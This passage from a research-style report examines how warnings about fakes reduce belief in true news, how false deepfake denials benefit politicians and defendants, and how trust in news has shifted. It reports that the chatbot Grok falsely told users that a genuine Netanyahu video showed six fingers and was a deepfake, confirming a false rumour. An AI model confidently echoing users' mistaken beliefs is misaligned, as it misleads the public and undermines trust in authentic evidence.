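Other results also suggest inoculation need not reduce belief in true information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information as more credible (by 0.20). In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson on judging accuracy made people slightly better at recognizing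 false statements that argued against climate action. It had practically no effect on their judgments of true statements, whether they supported climate action or argued for delaying it.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reported that a briefing raised the chance that participants would rank a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%. Ranking is a useful test because becoming equally doubtful about every claim doesn't change their order. Belief in true claims did not fall. But the improvement was only just statistically significant, and the experiment's main planned measure, the gap in average ratings, did not change significantly.

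In studies so far, warnings that falsehoods are everywhere have reduced belief in true news more than inoculation has. This may be because these warnings give people a reason to doubt without helping them decide which stories to doubt. But few experiments have compared the two approaches directly, and the difference could partly come from the headlines that researchers chose.

### Counting the beliefs gained and lost

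Even a small drop in belief in true news can matter if most of what people see is true. Suppose somebody sees 100 news items, 95 true and 5 false, and a warning lowers their chance of believing each false item by 10 percentage points and each true item by 3. On average, they would believe 0.5 fewer false items and 2.85 fewer true ones.

False beliefs prevented: 5 × 0.10 = 0.5

True beliefs lost: 95 × 0.03 = 2.85

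The warning affects false items more than three times as strongly as true ones, yet it costs almost six true beliefs for every false belief it prevents. If we write b for the share of items that are false, Δf for the drop in belief in false items and Δt for the drop in belief in true ones, the warning prevents more errors than it causes when:

b > Δt / (Δt + Δf)

With drops of 3 and 10 points, the balance tips once more than 3/13 of the items, or about 23%, are false.

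| Share of items that are false | False beliefs prevented per 100 items | True beliefs lost per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.85 |
| 23% | 2.3 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The share of false items is in dispute. Hameleers cites estimates that misinformation makes up less than 2% of what Americans read and watch, which would make the warning look even worse than in the example, but he notes that they leave out blogs, chat groups and closed communities. If someone gets most of their news from a conspiracy-minded chat group, more than 23% of the items they see might well be false, and for them the warning would do more good than harm. The share would also be higher if researchers counted misleading stories as well as plainly false ones.

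Estimates of the two drops also vary. The three-country experiment gives a rough idea of the range if we treat changes on its four-point scale as stand-ins for beliefs gained and lost. For Americans who read the fact-check naming its source, the break-even share is about 23%, the same as in the example. It is 33% for news coverage with context and 47% for coverage without it. These figures are crude because someone who moves from "very accurate" to the next step down may still believe the claim.

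If inoculation doesn't change belief in true news, as the larger reanalysis suggests, Δt is zero and the lesson helps no matter how rare false news is. But this is hard to establish. If 5% of items are false and the lesson lowers belief in them by 10 points, a drop of just over half a point in belief in true items would cancel the benefit. If each participant judged ten true headlines, an experiment would need well over 10,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. A typical experiment that finds "no significant effect" on true news can't rule out a drop that small.

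The calculation also counts every mistaken belief as equally harmful. In the original example, the warning is worthwhile if believing a false item does more than 5.7 times as much harm as doubting a true one. That could easily be the case if the false items promote a dangerous cure and the true ones are celebrity news, but it would not be if the true items include an evacuation order.

By the same arithmetic, raising belief in true news by one point would add 0.95 true beliefs per 100 items, nearly twice the number of false beliefs that the warning prevents. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a simulation that also supports trying to increase belief in true news. But it is not clear what kind of message would do this. Neither their own reassuring message nor the ones that Hameleers and van der Meer tested raised belief in true headlines above the control group's level.

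## Denying a real recording by calling it fake

Warnings about fakes can lower belief in true news as a side effect. People with something to hide can create the same doubt on purpose by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". They argued that authentic recordings become easier to deny once people know how convincing deepfakes can be.

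A false denial can help the liar by raising doubt about what is true, even without showing that any particular image or recording is fake. When images of police violence in Catalonia circulated in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had "seen fake photos that date back to 2012" and urged patience. A denial can also rally supporters against an accuser, since they can take the liar's side without deciding whether to believe the evidence. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said his opponents were releasing "phony" tapes of him to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts confirmed that the recordings were real.

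### Experiments with American politicians

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarizes five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants watched a video or read its transcript, in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants then saw a denial that the researchers had written in the politician's name, and others saw no response. One denial was that nobody can know what's true these days with so much misinformation around, and another was that the politician's opponents were to blame. Everyone then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

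Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each denial raised support compared with no response. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Denial | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising doubt about what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 | – | 0.14 |

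In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a denial. Denials of written reports worked even on people from the other party. Across the experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the party being blamed.

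It is less clear whether the denials made people disbelieve the reports. Three experiments found no significant change in belief, but the question was about "the story about the politician", which could mean either the scandal or the politician's version of it. When participants in the last experiment were asked whether the politician "really said" the remark, 44% of those who saw no response thought so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two denials. The remarks were all genuine, so most people who saw no denial still doubted a true report or were unsure about it.

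Claiming misinformation may add little to an ordinary denial. One experiment compared a claim of misinformation, a plain denial and an apology as responses to a written report. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that was not statistically significant. Politicians could always deny a written report, so much of the benefit may have existed long before deepfakes. Plain denials may also work better than they used to because people already have fakes in mind, but the experiment could not test this.

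The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the media got the story right. Trust also had little room to fall, since only 23–33% of people who saw no response said they trusted the media. And each participant saw only one or two denials, so the experiments can't measure the effect of years of denials.

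Schiff and colleagues also report that a fact-check can remove the liar's dividend. In one experiment, the gain in support fell to about zero among participants who read a statement rejecting the politician's claim straight after the claim itself. But the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, so there was little to remove. Outside an experiment, a fact-check usually arrives later, and many people never see it.

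### A deepfake claim against genuine video

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it was too early to conclude that false denials fail against video. In early 2024 they ran an online experiment in German with a final sample of 182 people, mostly students. Each participant watched a genuine English-language clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement from the politician, which either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

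Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

| Average rating | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
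| Video manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with the apology, or nearly one standard deviation. But the experiment had no group that saw no response, and admitting to being drunk at work probably harms a politician's reputation. The gap therefore combines two effects:

claim − apology = (claim − silence) + (silence − apology)

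Average leadership ratings were about 3.0 after an apology and 4.2 after a deepfake claim. This gap combines how much calling the video fake raises a politician's rating compared with saying nothing, and how much confessing lowers it. If a silent politician would have scored 3.5, the claim raised the rating by 0.7 points and confessing lowered it by 0.5. If a silent politician would have scored 4.2, the claim had no effect and confessing accounted for the whole gap.

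Grohmann and colleagues chose an apology for comparison because it was the customary response to video evidence of a misdeed before deepfakes. Their result shows that lying served a politician better than confessing with this audience, but not that the lie had to be about deepfakes. Blaming the slurred speech on illness or medication might have worked just as well.

We can get some idea of how much disbelief in the video mattered. The deepfake claim raised the manipulation rating by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher:

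0.94 × 0.22 ≈ 0.20

Disbelief in the video accounted for only about a sixth of the 1.22-point effect. The rest could come partly from people penalizing a confession or admiring a politician who fights back.

The 0.20 is uncertain. The researchers randomly chose which statement people read, but not what people believed about the video. Some people may have called the video manipulated because they liked the politician, which would make the 0.20 too high. The researchers also measured belief with a single question, which is a rough measure and could make the 0.20 too low.

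People who watched politician A and then read the apology gave an average manipulation rating of 4.09, which means they were undecided even though the politician had just accepted the video as real. Some may have counted ordinary editing as manipulation, although the question defined deepfakes. For politician B, the deepfake claim only moved the average from leaning towards "not manipulated" to undecided. A false denial may be useful even if it only makes people unsure.

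Grohmann and colleagues explain the result by people's general tendency to believe what others tell them. Participants had no reason to think the politician was lying, so they gave the denial some credence. If that is right, people can become over-suspicious of a recording because they are too trusting of the person who denies it.

### How far the results conflict

The German and American results could both be right even though they seem to conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. The German experiment did not include a politician who stayed silent, and the American one did not show an apology to people who watched videos. A deepfake claim could easily do better than a confession but no better than silence. In the German experiment, the part of the effect mediated by disbelief was about 0.16 standard deviations in leadership ratings. That is close to the 0.14 by which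 blaming opponents raised support in November 2022 when the evidence was a video, although leadership ratings and support are different measures.

There is still some disagreement about the message that anything could be fake. It failed to raise support against video in both American experiments, whereas a similar message in the German one made people more suspicious of the video. Several differences could explain this:

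- **Familiarity.** Grohmann and colleagues note that half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. The German participants didn't know the clips or the politicians.
- **Language.** The clips were in English. People listening to a foreign language may be less sure whether a speaker is slurring, and so readier to accept another explanation.
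- **Type of scandal.** Slowing a clip down can make speech sound slurred. Making a politician appear to say a whole offensive sentence is harder.
- **Wording.** In the American experiments, politicians claimed that the video was a deepfake, but said only that the written story was false. The deepfake claim implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, which may have sounded less likely.
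- **Date.** The share of American participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and the German experiment came more than a year later.

The main problem with applying these results now is that the American experiments ended before convincing AI video was widely available. Viewers who struggle to tell real clips from AI ones, as people did in *Sure Enough to Share?*, have more reason to take a deepfake claim seriously, so calling a real video fake may work better now than it did in 2022. A new experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same current video followed by a deepfake claim, a plain denial, an apology or nothing.

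### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about a genuine recording is justified when fakes are common. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat credibility as a probability to calculate how much doubt is justified. They imagine a voter who sees a political recording that a detector has checked and not flagged.

The model also allows for signed recordings. Some cameras and editing tools can attach a signed record of which device captured a file, when, and what edits followed. The model assumes that nobody can forge this record. As before, let π be the share of recordings that are fake, H the detector's detection rate and F its false positive rate. If k is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, the probability that an unsigned, unflagged recording is genuine is:

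P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − k)(1 − F) / [(1 − π)(1 − k)(1 − F) + π(1 − H)]

The numerator is the share of all recordings that are genuine, unsigned and unflagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are fakes the detector missed.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 unsigned recordings are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. The detector passes 665 of the 700 genuine recordings and 30 fakes, so a recording that passes has a 665/695, or about 96%, chance of being genuine. The liar's dividend in this model is the remaining 4%, which is the most doubt a liar could reasonably raise about a recording that passes.

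Now suppose that 90% of genuine recordings carry a signature. Only 70 genuine recordings remain unsigned, and about 67 of them pass the check. The same 30 fakes also pass, so an unsigned recording that passes is now genuine with probability 67/97, or 69%. The unsigned recordings are no different, but the probability is lower because most genuine recordings now have signatures. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of fakes.

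| Share of recordings that are fake | Probability genuine if nobody signs | Probability genuine if unsigned, when 90% of genuine recordings are signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% |
| 30% | 96% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% | 49% |

Without signatures, a recording's credibility falls fairly slowly as fakes become more common. Even if a detector catches only 70% of fakes, a recording that passes it has a 97% chance of being real when 10% of recordings are fake, and an 88% chance when 30% are. Credibility also depends on how common viewers think fakes are. Someone who believes that half of all recordings are fake, when the true share is 10%, will put the probability that a recording is real at 90% instead of 99%. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes therefore add to the liar's dividend.

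Darapaneni and colleagues welcome the falling credibility of unsigned recordings because it gives people a reason to sign. But a witness to an attack may have an old phone that can't sign recordings, and WhatsApp removes signature data from files by default. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), an article on the International Criminal Court (ICC), treats a missing signature as ordinarily neutral for older, reposted or conflict-zone material. This is compatible with the model if k describes recordings from a similar source. If hardly anyone in a war zone can sign a video, k is close to zero there, and an unsigned video is as credible as it would be if signatures didn't exist. A missing signature should therefore count against a recording only if a genuine recording from a similar source would probably have been signed.

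The formula leaves out the denial. Suppose that everyone shown in a fake denies it, but only a quarter of people shown in genuine recordings do. Of the unflagged recordings in the example without signatures, 30 fakes and about 166 genuine ones would be denied. A denied recording would then be genuine with probability 166/196, or 85%. If everyone shown in a genuine recording denied it too, denials would not help separate fakes from genuine recordings, and the probability would return to 96%. A denial is therefore weaker evidence of a fake when more liars use it, but the public may not adjust.

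Darapaneni and colleagues doubt that voters reason this way. They cite evidence that fabricated content persuades few people, and suggest that the greater harm may be that voters feel free to disbelieve genuine recordings. The model is a useful standard for judging how much doubt the evidence supports, but it doesn't predict how much doubt people will feel.

### Why a challenge can pay without persuading anyone

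A false denial works in public only if it makes at least some people unsure or sympathetic, but in court it can help the person making it even if no judge takes it seriously. Dashti calls a challenge based on possible AI manipulation "synthetic doubt". For example, a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might say that somebody cloned their voice.

One benefit of calling a real recording fake is delay. When the defence makes this claim, judges don't yet know whether it is true, and they must decide how closely to examine the recording. They may hear experts, look for other evidence of the same event, or order the other side to hand over files.

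Anyone can say that a video might be a deepfake, but showing that it is authentic may require the original file, the device, platform records, laboratory analysis and an expert witness. Prosecutors may be able to afford this, but victims' lawyers, local journalists and aid organizations may not. If they can't, judges may admit the recording but give it less weight, or they may have to make their case without it.

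The burden of proof also helps the accused. At the ICC, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, forbids placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. A defendant therefore doesn't have to prove that a video is fake. Judges who doubt one recording may still convict on other evidence, but when a single video is the main evidence, doubt about it comes close to reasonable doubt about guilt.

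Courts can't simply ignore these challenges, because some recordings really are fake. If judges refused to listen until somebody had proved fabrication, a defendant without money for experts could go to prison because of a deepfake. If judges demanded a full forensic examination of every video, they would lose a great deal of genuine evidence from war zones. Dashti proposes a test in three stages:

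1. The party offering the recording explains where it came from and how investigators collected and preserved it.
2. The party challenging it gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as inconsistent metadata, conflicting versions of the file or a watermark from an AI generator.
3. If the reason is good enough, judges examine the recording as closely as its importance and the seriousness of the doubt justify.

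Under this test, a lawyer could not get a closer review just by saying that deepfakes exist, pointing out that a video has no signature, or showing an unsupported screenshot of a detector score.

One objection is that the second stage makes the accused do some of the prosecution's work. Dashti replies that the accused needs to give only a reason, not proof, and that prosecutors must still prove guilt even if the challenge fails. ICC rules already require defendants to give notice if they plan to use an alibi, without making them prove their innocence. Judges could also ask for less from a defendant who has no access to the original file, or order the prosecution to hand it over first.

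The test would stop empty claims about AI, but a careful lawyer could still find a respectable reason to question much of the real footage from a war. Dashti's list of concrete reasons includes missing originals and unexplained compression, both of which are common in footage shared through messaging apps. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed challenge of this kind, so nobody knows how strictly judges would apply the test.

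### Rulings and proposed rules

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which the court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving but rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them. The Canadian Judicial Council cites the case in its non-binding guidance for judges, which calls such claims the "deepfake defence". The guidance advises judges not to accept a claim just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. According to Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, lawyers expect Canadian courts to see more accusations that real evidence is fake.

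*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two US rulings that limit such tactics. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but a federal court in New York reversed the judgment. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that jurors should not see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. Because the defence had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case, it could only have cast doubt on text messages in general.

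We can't use these rulings to estimate how often false claims succeed, because they cover only claims that judges recognized as unsupported. If a lawyer persuaded a court that a genuine video was fake, the record would look like a successful exposure of a deepfake. There would be no ruling if someone settled a case or withheld a genuine recording to avoid the cost of defending it.

The US committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has drafted Rule 901(c) for these disputes. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If it did, the party offering the item would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. At present, the offering party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the recording is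 often enough.

The draft makes an empty accusation harder to use than Dashti's test does, because the challenger needs evidence, not just a concrete reason. But a challenger who provides that evidence gains more, because even a genuine recording must then meet a higher standard. According to the committee's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, because that witness could be mistaken about a deepfake. A false claim backed by a plausible expert report could therefore keep out a genuine recording whose owner has no expert and no other footage.

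At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided that a rule on deepfakes was not yet warranted. It had found few examples of courts facing the problem, and only 15 of the judges who responded to a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Furman explains that the committee wants to keep a draft ready in case this changes, because technology moves faster than rulemaking. The committee also held back Rule 707, a separate proposal about evidence that openly comes from AI, such as the output of a facial recognition system.

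According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule was necessary. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could challenge US courts, but noted that few cases had come to light. If courts can't reliably tell a deepfake from a genuine recording by examining the file, the owner of a genuine recording will need witnesses or other evidence to clear it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of policymaking and how to define AI.

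## Public cases of disbelieved footage and surveys of trust

In the experiments and court cases above, somebody called a recording fake to protect themselves or a client. People can also disbelieve a recording even when the person in it insists it is real. That happened to Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March 2026 and, over a much longer period, to a Sudanese commander known as Hemedti.

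Such episodes help explain how over-suspicion spreads, but journalists report them because they are unusual, so we can't use them to judge whether over-suspicion has become more common. For that we need surveys that repeat the same question over many years. Several do this for trust in news, although someone who trusts a newspaper may still doubt a particular photograph.

### Netanyahu's proof-of-life videos

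The rumour that Netanyahu was dead began before the video that made it famous. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces it to March 9, in the second week of the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. Over the next few days, they also read hidden meaning into two US envoys' cancelled trip to Israel and Netanyahu's absence from a military cabinet meeting. A video posted on March 11 seemed to show him lying on a mound of rubble, but it was probably AI-generated, since one of the workers around him vanished.

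On March 12 he gave his first press briefing of the war. A screenshot from it appeared to show six fingers on one hand, because light on the bulge of his palm below the little finger made it look like an extra digit. Viewers reasoned that the video was AI-generated, and that the government would need a fake only if it was hiding his death or injury. One post on X making the claim got nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026).

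Fact-checkers at Snopes and PolitiFact quickly explained the illusion. But on March 13 Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this "a classic AI artifact" (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). Netanyahu then posted three more videos, and viewers found something wrong with each.

| Date | Video | What doubters pointed to |
|---|---|---|
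| March 12 | Press briefing | A "sixth finger" |
| March 15 | Ordering coffee in a café and holding up both hands | Coffee that never spilled, a cup that stayed full after a sip, a till that supposedly showed the year 2024 |
| March 16 | Talking to people outdoors | A ring that seemed to vanish from his finger |
| March 17 | Walking with US ambassador Mike Huckabee and holding up his hands again | Ears that supposedly didn't match older pictures |

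Grok called the café video a deepfake too. An AI detector scored it "96.9 percent AI-generated", though other detectors disagreed. On X, a Community Note, which is a correction written by users, labeled the outdoor video fake because of the vanishing ring. Compression or dropped frames had probably made the ring disappear.

There was strong evidence that the café video was real. Chowdhury's outlet, BOOM, sent it to the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. None found significant evidence of AI manipulation. They attributed odd pixels around the cup to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background to a phone's portrait mode. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI either. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis of the videos, but found that the till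 showed a date in 2026. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched a video that a design studio had posted the previous September.

It is hard to say how many people remained unconvinced. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, but that count would include people mocking or correcting the rumour. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. The evidence in the article is posts and comments, which come from the people most eager to argue. The article has no measure of what the wider public believed before and after each video.

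### Why more videos did not settle the matter

Each new video was the same kind of evidence as the one in dispute. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that Netanyahu is dead, and is sure that he would post a video if he were alive. If he were dead, the viewer thinks, there is an 80% chance that the government would post a convincing fake. After one video, the viewer should put the chance that he is dead at:

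(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 26%

A viewer who put the chance of such a fake at only 5% would go from 30% to about 2%. Further videos would barely change the first viewer's estimate, because a government that could fake one could probably fake the next. The café's own pictures and Huckabee's appearance should have counted for more, since a cover-up would then have needed help from a business and a foreign government.

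An 80% estimate of the chance that the Netanyahu footage was fake was far too high, but official accounts do sometimes post fakes. After the February strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a photograph of a child's bloodstained backpack that the news agency AFP judged very likely to be AI-generated.

Holding up five fingers didn't help much either. It answered the claim about the briefing, but Chopra notes that newer image generators have largely stopped producing extra fingers, so Netanyahu would probably have had five on each hand in the new video even if it were a good fake.

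A long video also gives suspicious viewers a great many things to check. If each detail in a genuine video has an independent 1% chance of looking odd, a crowd that checks 300 details will find at least one oddity with probability:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An oddity found this way is weak evidence of a fake because viewers would almost certainly have found one in genuine footage too. But the doubters in this case treated each oddity as proof, and they were no less confident after it was explained. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told Chowdhury that when people learn that a key part of their claim is wrong, they "just move straight to the next so-called piece of evidence".

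Grok made the problem worse by seeming to confirm what users thought they had seen. Someone who had read the posts about six fingers might have taken Grok's reply as a second source, but it cited the same misread picture. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, said that people turn to such tools because they seem neutral. He also described a lasting burden on groups that document war crimes, which now verify their footage before anyone has questioned it because they expect somebody to call it AI-generated.

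### Hemedti's rumoured death

A similar rumour has lasted for years in Sudan. War broke out there in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Early in the war, army supporters spread the claim that he was dead and that all recordings of him were AI-generated. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* reports that independent analysis found the recordings genuine with high confidence. In other versions of the rumour, a twin, a double or a humanoid robot was appearing in his place.

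Almost eight months into the war, Hemedti appeared on video touring several African countries. The online magazine Geeska wrote that this instantly disproved the speculation. But Sudan Tribune (2026) describes a prominent pro-army commentator who analysed Hemedti's voice and movements at an official appearance and claimed that he was a robot or a body double.

A survey that the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports published in February 2025 gives the best figures on how many people doubted that videos of Hemedti were real. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead, 52.6% believed it was real and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure (Mohamed, 2025, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*).

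The 47.4% includes people who hadn't made up their minds, so the share who thought the video was fake is smaller. Respondents may also have had different videos in mind. By then a deepfake of Hemedti singing an army song was circulating as a joke, and anyone who distrusted that one was right. There is no earlier survey to compare with, so the figure can't show whether Sudanese viewers had become more suspicious.

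Mohamed attributes the distrust to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Some people thought Hemedti deserved to die for what he had done, and others hoped his death would end the war. In the same survey, 33.1% of 557 respondents said they had felt happy at the news. But Mohamed doesn't report whether these respondents were the ones who later distrusted the videos, a comparison that would test the explanation better.

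Reactions to another Sudanese recording support it indirectly. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his post on X and found that 91.4% rejected the claim and 1.9% accepted it. So people on Sudanese social media didn't believe every claim that a recording was AI-generated. Many of those replying already distrusted Ardol.

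They also had technical reasons. Some pointed out that the recording had overlapping voices and local slang, which they thought AI could not yet produce, and African Arguments confirms that voice cloning handled Sudanese dialects badly at the time. The most-liked replies may also have come mainly from Ardol's opponents. The comparison fits motivated reasoning, but people may simply have been responding to better evidence in one case than in the other.

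### Macron's remarks on riot images

Some public claims about AI fakes are too vague to classify as right or wrong. In October 2026, protests over living costs in France turned into rioting and looting. US president Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence. On October 21 French president Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest and said, "We’ve seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, notes that he didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

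Macron was right that such images existed. *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation* (Kliszcz, 2026) reports that misleading posts about the protests were spreading, some with material from earlier years. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Le Monde report on allegedly AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator dressed as the Pink Panther. But there was also plenty of genuine footage of violence. Macron named no image, so nobody can say he dismissed a real one, and his remarks aren't an example of over-suspicion or of the liar's dividend. They could still have made people doubt genuine footage, and the person who filmed it would have had no specific accusation to answer.

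Misleading images are often not AI-generated. AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the war in the Middle East by April 2026, and only a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so the share among all false posts may be different. Still, someone who assumes that every suspicious war picture is AI-generated will often be wrong about how it misleads, and may not notice that it is an old photograph with a new caption.

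### Trust in news over ten years

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2016 how much they trust the information they get from different sources. The table shows the share who had at least "some" trust, as reported in Pew's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). The party columns include people who lean towards each party.

| Survey | National news, all adults | National news, Democrats | National news, Republicans | Social media, all adults |
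|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 76% | 83% | 70% | 34% |
| June 2021 | 58% | 78% | 35% | 27% |
| August 2022 | 61% | 77% | 42% | 33% |
| March 2025 | 67% | 81% | 53% | 41% |
| September 2025 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 37% |
| September 2026 | 62% | 73% | 50% | 38% |

Trust in national news fell 18 points between 2016 and June 2021, well before most people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. Since August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, it has gone up and down but ended almost where it started. Pew has changed the wording of its questions, so small differences between surveys taken years apart may mean little.

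Other surveys, however, found that trust fell over the past year. In a series reported in NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026), the share of Americans who trust the news fell from 30% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, the lowest in the series. YouGov (2026) also found that trust had declined for most of the 48 news outlets it asked about, though their ranking had changed little.

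The two series conflict partly because of timing. Pew's six-point rise starts from a low in September 2025, and the level of trust it measured in September 2026 was still five points below that of March 2025. NewscastStudio published its figures in June, so trust may also have recovered over the summer. The two series agree better over a longer period. The series NewscastStudio published fell from 38% in 2017 to 26% in 2022, rose to 32% in 2023 and 2024, and then fell to 25%. It is now one point lower than in 2022, while Pew's is one point higher.

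### What AI can and cannot explain

Party politics explains the earlier fall much better than AI does. Between 2016 and June 2021, trust in national news halved among Republicans, from 70% to 35%, but fell by only five points among Democrats. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In a separate Pew Research Center survey in December 2025, 61% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans expressed confidence in journalists.

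AI could have contributed to the more recent declines, but the details don't clearly support this. If AI fakes had made people distrust what they see, we would expect trust in social media to fall most, since people see so many fakes there. Instead it rose from 33% in August 2022 to 38% in September 2026. About half of adults under 30 have at least some trust in information from social media, twice the share among those aged 65 and over.

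Distrust also rose unevenly across outlets. NewscastStudio reports that it rose in a year by nine points for CBS News, eight for Fox News and two for CNN. A general fear of fake footage would probably have affected the three broadcasters more equally, so viewers may have been reacting to something about CBS and Fox in particular.

AI could still have affected trust. Trust might have risen further without it, or fear of fakes might have pushed some people away from the news and others towards familiar outlets, leaving the average unchanged. To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask the same people every year how much AI content they think they see and how much they trust the news.

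These surveys also don't measure whether people believe genuine photographs and videos. Someone can trust a newspaper and still doubt an unlabelled clip on X, or distrust the newspaper for its politics without thinking its pictures are fake. The two kinds of doubt sometimes coincide, as when social media users falsely accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran.

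Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI misjudged real posts more often as the year went on, which is the closest thing to a trend in belief about images. But people join that forum to look for fakes, and the posts they judged changed from month to month. A better test would show the same genuine pictures to a new random sample of the public every year, mixed with a fixed share of current AI-generated pictures, and let people answer "I don't know".

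## How AI-text detectors work and how often they flag human writing

People are not very good at recognizing AI-written text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 application essays. Using the officers' ratings to pick the AI essay from a pair of one AI and one human essay would have worked about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers treated the classifications of GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, as the correct answers. Such detectors are software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The best ones are far more accurate than the officers were, but they also sometimes flag human writing, and some other detectors flag most of it.

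### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. A simple detector runs a finished text through such a model, notes the probability of each token that actually comes next, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

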